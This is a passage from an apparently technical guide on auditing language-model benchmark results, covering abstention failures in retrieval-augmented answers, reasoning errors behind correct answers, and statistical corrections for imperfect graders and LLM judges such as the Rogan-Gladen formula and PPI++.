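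*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a rule for classifying failures using two scores. Context recall measures whether the retrieved text contains what the answer needed, and faithfulness measures whether that text supports the model's answer. Low recall indicates a retrieval failure, while adequate recall with low faithfulness indicates a generation failure. If both scores are adequate, the reference or the judge may be wrong, so the case goes to a person.

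On 600 simulated wrong answers with known causes, this rule agreed with the true cause 91% of the time and left 34 cases undetermined. Real failures are harder to classify because they can have two causes at once. The rule can also miss cases where the model answers a different question from the one asked. If the model answers "in March 2019" when asked why the bridge closed, the text supports the date and contains the cause, so both scores may be high. A reviewer then has to notice the mismatch.

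### Should the model have declined to answer?

When the evidence is insufficient, a model can say so, guess, or confidently state something false. Joren and colleagues recorded these outcomes for their 115 human-labelled cases. The table shows their percentages as counts, in the order correct, declined, wrong.

| Model | Sufficient context (63 cases) | Insufficient context (52 cases) |
|---|---|---|
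| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53, 1, 9 | 5, 26, 21 |
| GPT-4o | 52, 3, 8 | 12, 32, 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54, 7, 2 | 5, 28, 19 |

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) treats a wrong answer given without the necessary evidence as a model error, because the model should have recognised that the evidence was missing. It lists this "abstention failure" among the errors of the generation stage. In its example, a user asks how much money a company raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The retrieved text covers 2018 but contains nothing about fundraising, and the model states as fact that the company raised no funds. Better retrieval cannot prevent this mistake if the document collection does not contain the answer.

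The opposing view is that the model did what the test required. Many prompts, like the one in PeerQA, do not offer the option to decline, and many benchmarks give a refusal the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise the score. Guesses are also often right. On three larger datasets, Joren and colleagues found that leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions for which an automatic rater had labelled the context insufficient. Some were yes-or-no questions, and on others the model could supply the missing information from memory. In the table, 12 of the 20 answers that GPT-4o gave without sufficient context were correct, compared with 5 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 26.

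Both views are reasonable, but the first is about how the model should behave and the second is about what the test rewarded. Raters should record insufficient evidence and unsupported claims separately. An unsupported claim should count against the model if the instructions allowed it to decline, or if the system's users would rely on it to decline.

A separate label is useful because models differ so much in how often they decline to answer. When given neutral text in the study by Pagadala and colleagues, Gemma declined 57.8% of the time and Nemotron 0.6%. Adding a confident wrong answer to the prompt lowered Gemma's rate by 31.9 points. Even irrelevant text may encourage a model to answer. Joren and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved text but only 52% with it. A model that declines with no text might still guess when given the wrong text,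 which is another reason to include unhelpful text in an evidence swap.

### Mistakes that remain after repair

Physics problems usually contain all the information they need, so once experts have repaired the questions, missing evidence rarely explains a wrong answer. After their audit, Ansari and colleagues looked at 45 questions, out of 462, on which GPT-5.6-Sol still gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts, and described three recurring kinds of mistake.

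The first is answering a related question instead of the one asked, as in the earlier symmetry-factor example. Another question concerned light from a sodium lamp passing through two slits. All four attempts derived an expression equivalent to the reference but used the wavelength that the question had explicitly excluded.

The model also overlooked cases that the question allowed. In one problem, it accepted the claim that a system of electrons was superconducting, which was true for only part of the allowed range of hopping rates. The range included zero, at which the electrons cannot move between sites and the system cannot superconduct.

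In other problems, the model applied a valid result outside its scope. When a projectile explodes in flight, the centre of mass of the fragments follows a simple path while they are all in the air. In all four attempts at a question about this, the model applied that fact to the places where the fragments landed. But the argument works only for positions measured at the same instant, and some fragments may land before others. In three attempts at another problem, the model copied a minus sign from a paper's correct calculation of a different quantity.

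Ansari and colleagues do not report how many of the 45 questions fit each pattern. Some of the 45 may also still have faulty references. Reviewers had checked only 12 of the 116 questions left in HLE-Physics for faults, and the model still mostly missed 19 of the 116, so at least seven of those 19 had not been checked.

### A benchmark where most failures are the model's

Low benchmark scores are not always mainly the benchmark's fault, despite what audits like this one could suggest. *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 elementary tasks such as counting objects in a picture, is a counterexample. Eighteen models made 58,752 attempts and failed 5,823 times. Of these failures, 95% were wrong answers, 3% were refusals and 2% hit the length limit. Only five, or 0.1%, were errors in the test software.

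A language model then checked the wrong answers and flagged 3% of them as possibly correct or defensible. If it flagged the right answers and missed none, about 92% of all failures were real mistakes by the models. In the physics audit, the model was at fault in only 19 of the 308 cases (6%).

Much of this difference probably comes from when the checking took place. *Humanity's First Exam* had people attempt the tasks before any final scores were calculated, and kept a group of related tasks only if at least three out of four people solved the original task. It then removed 115 of the remaining 251 groups, nearly half, because of ambiguity, wrong references, grading problems or variants that changed the task. The published scores therefore exclude these groups.

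The 3% figure is less certain than the count of software errors. The checker, Claude Fable 5.2, was one of the models under test, and it read only one failed answer per model and task. No human annotators validated its labels beyond spot checks. The tasks were also chosen to make models fail, so the results are weak evidence about error rates in everyday use. Still, evaluation errors would outnumber the models' own errors only if the 3% figure were wrong by a very large factor.

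Some of the mistakes resemble those in physics. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the detail that had changed. The checker also found 132 failures to carry out simple text procedures. In 42 of these, the model worked out the correct result but wrote a different final answer.

### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

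The reverse also happens. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, labelling the final answer and the reasoning separately.

| Final answer | Reasoning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | No error found | 130 |
| Correct | Contains an error | 24 |
| Wrong | Contains an error | 83 |

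A grader that checks only final answers would pass the 24 solutions in the second row, which make up about 16% of all correct answers. Most of their errors did not affect the conclusion. Eight were in an approach that the model later repaired or abandoned, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that did not change the requested result. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for the answer.

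One of these two was about a violin with a mute on its bridge. Part of the question was whether a certain resonance frequency would go up or down. The model answered "down" on the grounds that the amplitude of the resonance decreases, but amplitude and frequency are different quantities. The frequency does fall, because the mute adds mass. The same reasoning would have given the wrong answer to a similar question where amplitude and frequency moved in opposite directions.

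To locate errors consistently, Yeadon and colleagues mark the first numbered step that makes a false claim, even if the model later corrects it. They don't count an abandoned approach as an error unless the model made a false statement while trying it, or a missing proof unless the claim itself is false.

Their guidance includes a problem in which an object falls from height R. The solution gives the height as 2R in step 2, then makes a separate mistake about a displacement in step 7. That second mistake determines the final number, but the first error is in step 2. The rule avoids a difficult judgement about which mistake mattered most, so it does not identify the cause of a wrong answer. Evaluators who need the cause can correct the first false step and work through the rest again. Here the answer would still be wrong, so they would also have to record step 7.

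Even with this rule, it is hard to find the exact step where an error occurs. In a pilot with six annotators, pairs agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 93% of cases and on whether the solution contained an error in 86%, but on the exact step in only 43%. The lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 solutions with correct answers and faulty reasoning. The presence of an error is therefore safer to report than its location. Raters also often disagree about the kind of reasoning failure.

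Yeadon and colleagues also tested whether knowing the reference answer helps language models find errors in reasoning. With the reference answer, eight models flagged a larger share of the solutions with wrong answers, by 30 percentage points on average. They did not measurably improve on the 24 solutions that had correct answers but faulty reasoning. When the prompt presented a solution's own wrong answer as the correct one, seven of these models flagged a share of the faulty solutions that was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer, and also lower than with no reference answer.

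Checking reasoning against a wrong reference answer can thus hide the mistakes an audit is meant to find. The experiment tested only language models, but human raters can avoid the same risk with little extra effort by marking the first false step before they see the reference answer.

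## Correcting a score and deciding when to trust the metric

If an audit measures how often a grader errs, evaluators can use those error rates to estimate the accuracy behind a score. The calculation needs four quantities:

- p, the true accuracy, or the share of answers that are correct
- q, the observed pass rate, or the share of answers that the grader accepts
- a, the false-rejection rate, or the share of correct answers that the grader rejects
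- b, the false-acceptance rate, or the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts

A share p of all answers is correct, and the grader passes 1 − a of them. The remaining share, 1 − p, is wrong, and the grader passes b of those. The pass rate is therefore

q = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b = b + p(1 − a − b).

Solving for p gives

p = (q − b) / (1 − a − b).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges. In the earlier invented example of 100 answers, the grader rejected 12 of 63 correct answers (a = 0.190) and accepted 9 of 37 wrong ones (b = 0.243). The pass rate was 60%, so the formula gives (0.60 − 0.243)/(1 − 0.190 − 0.243) = 63%, the true accuracy.

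False rejections and false acceptances cancel out when p = b/(a + b). Below that accuracy the score is too high, and above it the score is too low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same criticism. The judge missed 12.9% of the true matches and reported a match for 3.2% of the other pairs, so its errors cancel when about 20% of pairs are true matches. With these error rates, the formula leaves a raw match rate of 20% unchanged but reduces a raw match rate of 5% to about 2%.

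### When the formula breaks down

The formula depends on three assumptions:

- The human labels behind a and b are right, and they use the same definition of "correct" as the score.
- The error rates apply to the answers being scored. They can come from a set with a different share of correct answers, but not from one with a different kind of answer. Exact match, for example, rejects far more correct answers when they are full sentences than when they are single names.
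- The grader does better than guessing, so that 1 − a − b is above zero.

If 1 − a − b is zero, the grader passes right and wrong answers equally often, and its pass rate gives no information about accuracy. If it is only slightly above zero, small errors in q cause large errors in the estimate of p. At 0.1, an error of one percentage point in q moves the estimate by ten percentage points.

The formula can also give impossible results, such as a negative estimated accuracy when b = 11% and the pass rate is 8%. Evaluators can report zero in that case, but they should also check whether b applies to these answers.

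### Exact match on 141 answers

In the earlier pilot by Feng and colleagues, exact match missed 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. It passed 67 of the 141 answers, so q = 47.5%, a = 41.7% and b = 0. The formula gives 0.475/0.583, or 81.6%. This equals the share that people had marked correct (115/141) because the error rates come from the same answers. Containment, the looser rule, passed 98 of the same answers, or 69.5%. With its own error rates of 16.5% and 7.7%, the formula also gives 81.6%.

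The formula is useful when the same grader scores new, unlabelled answers. Suppose exact match again passes 47.5% of them. Finding no false acceptances among 26 wrong answers is compatible with a false-acceptance rate, b, of up to about 11%. With b = 11%, the estimate falls to (0.475 − 0.11)/(1 − 0.417 − 0.11), or about 77%.

The uncertainty in *a* matters even more. The 95% interval for 48 out of 115 runs from about 33% to 51%. Even with *b* fixed at zero, the true accuracy could still be anywhere from 71% to 97%. A corrected score without an interval can look much more precise than it is.

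### How grading errors reversed a choice

Feng and colleagues were mainly interested in how grading errors affect decisions. They had two models each answer 300 questions from three public datasets, then state how likely each answer was to be correct. A developer can use this raw confidence directly or adjust it with a rule fitted to graded answers, and usually chooses between the two by comparing Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the grade (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

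The team fitted and selected the rules using only exact-match grades, separately for each model and dataset. It then compared the selected rules with raw confidence on held-out answers that two annotators had labelled. A second test used new questions. The table shows the selected rules' Brier score minus that of raw confidence, so a negative number means the selected rules did better.

| Test | By exact-match grades | By human labels | 95% interval, human labels |
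|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 141 answers | −0.239 | +0.103 | 0.033 to 0.166 |
| New questions, 144 answers | −0.121 | +0.017 | −0.031 to 0.060 |

In the pilot, both columns used the same answers and confidence values. Changing only the grades reversed which option was better.

For example, exact match rejected one correct answer that had a raw confidence of 1.00 and an adjusted confidence of 0.72. Measured against the human label, the squared error is 0 for the raw confidence and 0.28² = 0.08 for the adjusted confidence, so the raw confidence scores better. The exact-match grade reverses this ranking, because the squared errors become 1.00 for the raw confidence and 0.72² = 0.52 for the adjusted confidence.

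For any two rules with confidences x and y, a grading error changes the difference between their squared errors by

−2(x − y)(grade − truth).

Here the change is −2 × (0.72 − 1.00) × (0 − 1) = −0.56. It is zero if both rules have the same confidence. A false rejection always helps the less confident rule, and a false acceptance always helps the more confident one. Exact match's errors in the pilot were all false rejections, so they added up instead of cancelling. Rules fitted to such grades also assign low confidence to answers that are usually right, which is why they withheld so many correct answers in the pilot.

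The reversal is well supported for the pilot as a whole but not for its parts. Five of the six model-dataset combinations showed an effect in the same direction, but only one had an interval that excluded zero. On the new questions, the interval excludes zero only if the models' refusals count as failures.

The team designed its own grader, FactForm, to avoid one-sided errors. A language model writes Wikipedia searches from the question alone and condenses the results into a short note. A judge then fills in a fixed form. If the answer matches a reference, it gets full marks. Otherwise the judge relies on the note, and uses its own knowledge only if the note does not settle the matter. A program turns the form into a score, which makes up 90% of the grade. The other 10% is the judge's estimated probability that the answer is correct.

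For the comparison of graders in the first section, the team drew 998 answers and had people label 400 of them. These were all 167 on which FactForm disagreed with an ordinary judge and a random 233 of the rest, weighted to represent the full set. FactForm had the lowest average error, at 0.077, followed by the yes-or-no judge, at 0.112. But an ordinary judge did better on answers that the dataset's own labels marked correct, and FactForm's lead in average error disappeared when the team replaced the underlying model with GPT-6.1 Terra.

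It is also unclear whether better grading leads to better choices. On the 998 answers, choosing a rule by FactForm's grades gave a very slightly worse rule than choosing by human labels, and the same was true of six of the other eight graders. Only exact match and word overlap led to a clearly worse choice. All the evidence comes from short factual questions in English.

### How rankings flip

Suppose model A is right 80% of the time and model B 75%. The grader accepts no wrong answers, but it rejects 10% of A's correct answers and only 2% of B's, perhaps because A writes longer sentences.

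| | True accuracy | False-rejection rate | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 10% | 80% × 0.90 = 72% |
| Model B | 75% | 2% | 75% × 0.98 = 73.5% |

If the grader rejects 2% of model B's correct answers, B scores higher than the stronger model A once the grader rejects more than about 8.1% of A's correct answers.

If a and b are the same for both models, the observed gap is

q_A − q_B = (1 − a − b)(p_A − p_B).

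If the grader has the same error rates for both models and does better than guessing, the gap between their scores shrinks but the same model stays ahead. With a = 10% and b = 5%, the scores are 73% and 68.75%, so the gap is 4.25 points instead of 5. The order can reverse if only the false-rejection rates are equal. If the grader rejects 10% of both models' correct answers but accepts 20% of B's wrong ones and none of A's, B scores 72.5% and A scores 72%.

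Large differences of this kind have occurred in practice. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes a mathematics test of 1,324 problems on a public ranking of open models. The old grading script looked for the answer in one prescribed closing sentence, but DeepSeek models usually put theirs in a LaTeX box, which the script could not read. When the company regraded all 3,751 models with a better script, scores rose by 4.66 points on average, but Qwen models' scores more than doubled and DeepSeek models' nearly tripled. If the new grades are right, the old script had rejected almost two thirds of DeepSeek's correct answers. The top 20 on this test changed substantially.

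The old ranking was misleading as a test of mathematics because it also depended on whether models followed the format. Penalizing models for not following it would be reasonable in a test of following instructions, since the prompt included examples of the format.

Language-model judges can also favour some models over others. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) graded models using another model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The judge marks these shared errors as correct, so judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underrated stronger models because a judge rejects every correct answer to a question it gets wrong. Even a perfect model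 would score no higher than the judge's own accuracy. Reliable reference answers should reduce the problem, but Kim and colleagues sensibly advise measuring error rates for each pair of model and judge.

### A simpler rule for a random sample of failures

Evaluators who have read only failures cannot estimate a and b, but they can estimate f, the share of failures that are really correct. Failures make up 1 − q of all answers, so the corrected score is

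q + (1 − q)f.

In the exact-match pilot, 48 of the 74 answers marked as failures were correct, so f = 64.9% and the corrected score is 47.5% + 52.5% × 0.649 = 81.6%. In practice, f is estimated from a sample. If an evaluator reads 100 random failures from a large set with the same pass rate and finds 65 correct, the 95% interval for f is about 55% to 74%, which puts the corrected score between about 77% and 86%.

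The rule assumes that false acceptances are negligible. If a share g of the passing answers is wrong, the evaluator also has to subtract qg. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers their test dataset's original labels marked incorrect were factually correct, and about 4% of those marked correct were factually wrong. If labels with these error shares passed 60% of a model's answers, the simple rule would give a corrected score of 72%, and the full calculation 69.6%.

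The rule does not work if the evaluator reads only the lowest-scoring failures. Suppose a grader fails 400 of 1,000 answers, and the evaluator reads the 80 with the lowest scores and finds 35 correct, as in PeerQA. The rule would raise the score from 60% to 77.5%. But any number of the 320 unread failures could be correct, so even if all 600 accepted answers are correct, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 63.5% to 95.5%.

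The error could go in either direction. Answers with the lowest scores may be more likely to be wrong than other failures, or they may include more correct answers with unusual wording. PeerQA's own 43.75% is even harder to use because the study set no pass mark, so there is no pass rate to correct.

### Correcting a large automatic score with a few human labels

A judge can grade thousands of answers, while people can label only a few hundred. The judge's score therefore has a small sampling error, but it may be biased. The human score is unbiased but has a wide confidence interval. Combining the two can give a better estimate than either one alone.

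In this invented example, a judge passes 70% of 2,000 answers. People label 200 other answers, drawn at random from the same source, and the judge grades these too.

| | Human: correct | Human: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passed | 108 | 24 | 132 |
| Judge failed | 12 | 56 | 68 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The human accuracy in the sample is 60%, and the judge's error rates are a = 10% and b = 30%. The judge passed 66% of the sample but 70% of the larger set, so the larger set probably contains somewhat more correct answers. The methods differ in how much they adjust for these four points:

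estimate = human accuracy in the sample + k × (judge's pass rate on the large set − judge's pass rate in the sample).

The error-rate formula is equivalent to k = 1/(1 − a − b), which is 1.67 here. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses k = 1, so it subtracts the judge's average error in the sample from the judge's score on the large set. A tuned version, PPI++, chooses k to make the interval as narrow as possible. Here, 81.8% of the answers the judge passed were correct, and 17.6% of those it failed were correct. The best k is 0.58, which is the difference between these shares multiplied by 2,000/2,200.

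| Method | k | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | – | 70% | 68% to 72% |
| Human labels alone | 0 | 60% | 53% to 67% |
| PPI++ | 0.58 | 62.3% | 57% to 68% |
| PPI | 1 | 64% | 58% to 70% |
| Error-rate formula | 1.67 | 66.7% | 58% to 75% |

The judge's interval is the narrowest, but it covers only sampling error, not the judge's bias. The error-rate formula gives a wider interval than the human labels alone, so in this case using the judge doesn't make the estimate more precise.

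In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on real data. They used people's votes on which of two models had answered better, and kept 10% as the human-labelled sample. In some comparisons, the 90% intervals based on the judge alone missed the true result in all 1,000 random splits of the data. PPI++ and the error-rate formula both gave reliable intervals, but they were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with the formula.

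The formula improves on human labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough. Under a condition that Lee and colleagues derived for large samples, a judge whose two error rates are both 10% helps if the true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. If both rates are above about 15%, the judge never helps. None of the seven judges they tested on human preference votes was accurate enough to help.

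In their planning example, about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than ten points. Most uses would need more, because the pass rate in that example equals b, which makes the estimated accuracy zero. With the same judge and a true accuracy of about two thirds, their formula gives an interval of about 17 points for 200 labels, and narrowing it to ten points would take more than 500.

An important advantage of the formula over PPI is that it still works when the labelled sample has a different share of correct answers from the answers being scored, as long as a and b stay the same. Suppose a = 10%, b = 30% and the true accuracy is 50%, so the judge passes 60%. If only 25% of the labelled answers are correct, the judge's score in that sample is 20 points too high. PPI would subtract those 20 points from 60% and get 40%, while the formula would still give 50%. Evaluators who can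 draw a random sample from the answers they are scoring should therefore use PPI++, and those who have to reuse an older labelled set should consider the formula.

### Agreement and comparisons between models

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends at least 30 random human labels for each model or condition. The evaluator must adjust the judge's prompt on separate answers, because a judge tuned to the labelled sample will make fewer errors there than elsewhere. Random selection matters because most prediction-powered inference methods for evaluating AI assume that earlier results did not influence which items people labelled, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

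A judge's value also depends on its correlation with people, ρ. With m human labels among N answers in total, PPI++ is about as precise as

m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

human labels would be alone. In the invented example, ρ² is 0.385, so the 200 labels are worth about 308. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using a judge below 0.2.

A score may still need correcting when the metric agrees well with people. Arawjo had six language models grade 860 student essays on four topics, whose human grades did not differ significantly by topic. The models' averaged grades agreed well with the human grades (κ = 0.66), but they overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those on another by 0.06. In a standard test on the models' grades, the difference between topics was highly significant (p = 0.0002), but it was no longer significant after correction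 with 30 human labels per topic (p = 0.31). The same thing could happen when comparing two language models instead of two topics, and agreement across all the answers would not reveal it.

Evaluators who compare models should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each model. If they use the same a and b for both, the formula only divides the observed gap by 1 − a − b, which enlarges the gap but cannot change which model is ahead. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 3 well below Qwen 2.5.

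| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using shared error rates made the mistake much worse. PPI++ gave the right direction but overestimated the lead, and its interval missed the true value. The judge was hardly better than guessing on Gemma 3's answers, where 1 − a − b was 0.09, versus 0.38 for Qwen 2.5. Fiedler recommends reporting this quantity for each model, along with the difference between models, and making weaker claims when the judge is poor or the difference is large.

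These checks can miss problems. On the mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference in judge quality was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Yet the formula with shared error rates gave Qwen 2.5 a clear lead of 8.9 points. When two models are nearly tied, a small difference in how the grader treats them can determine which one ranks higher.

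### A checklist for reading a published breakdown

How much each check matters depends on how the reader wants to use the result. For instance, finding faulty questions requires a less rigorous audit than correcting a score or ranking models.

| What to check | Reasons for distrust |
|---|---|
| What each percentage is a share of | The text applies a share of the lowest-scoring answers to all failures, or counts a whole task as faulty because one part is. |
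| How the evaluators chose the answers | They do not explain the selection, or they chose answers that one model had failed and then compared that model with others. |
| Whether they read passing answers | They read only failures but still report a corrected score. |
| What the raters saw | The raters knew the grades, or read an AI-written verdict before forming their own. |
| Whether the raters could judge the subject | The answers need specialist knowledge that the raters may not have had. |
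| How often independent raters agreed | Only one person labelled the answers, or the report compares only overall totals. |
| How the classes work | No class covers faulty references or grading errors, or a different order of tests would change the largest class. |
| What counts as correct | The main result depends on how raters treat partly correct answers, and the report gives only one version. |
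| How the evaluators identified reasoning errors | They did not check whether the supplied text was sufficient. |
| Whether the numbers and examples fit | The shares do not add up, or a published example contradicts its label. |
| What changed between the original and corrected scores | The evaluators dropped questions and replaced the grader at the same time, without reporting the separate effects. |
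| Whether error rates are separate for each model | One set of error rates corrects every model's score. |
| What the interval covers | It reflects the thousands of automatic grades but not the small number of human labels behind the correction. |
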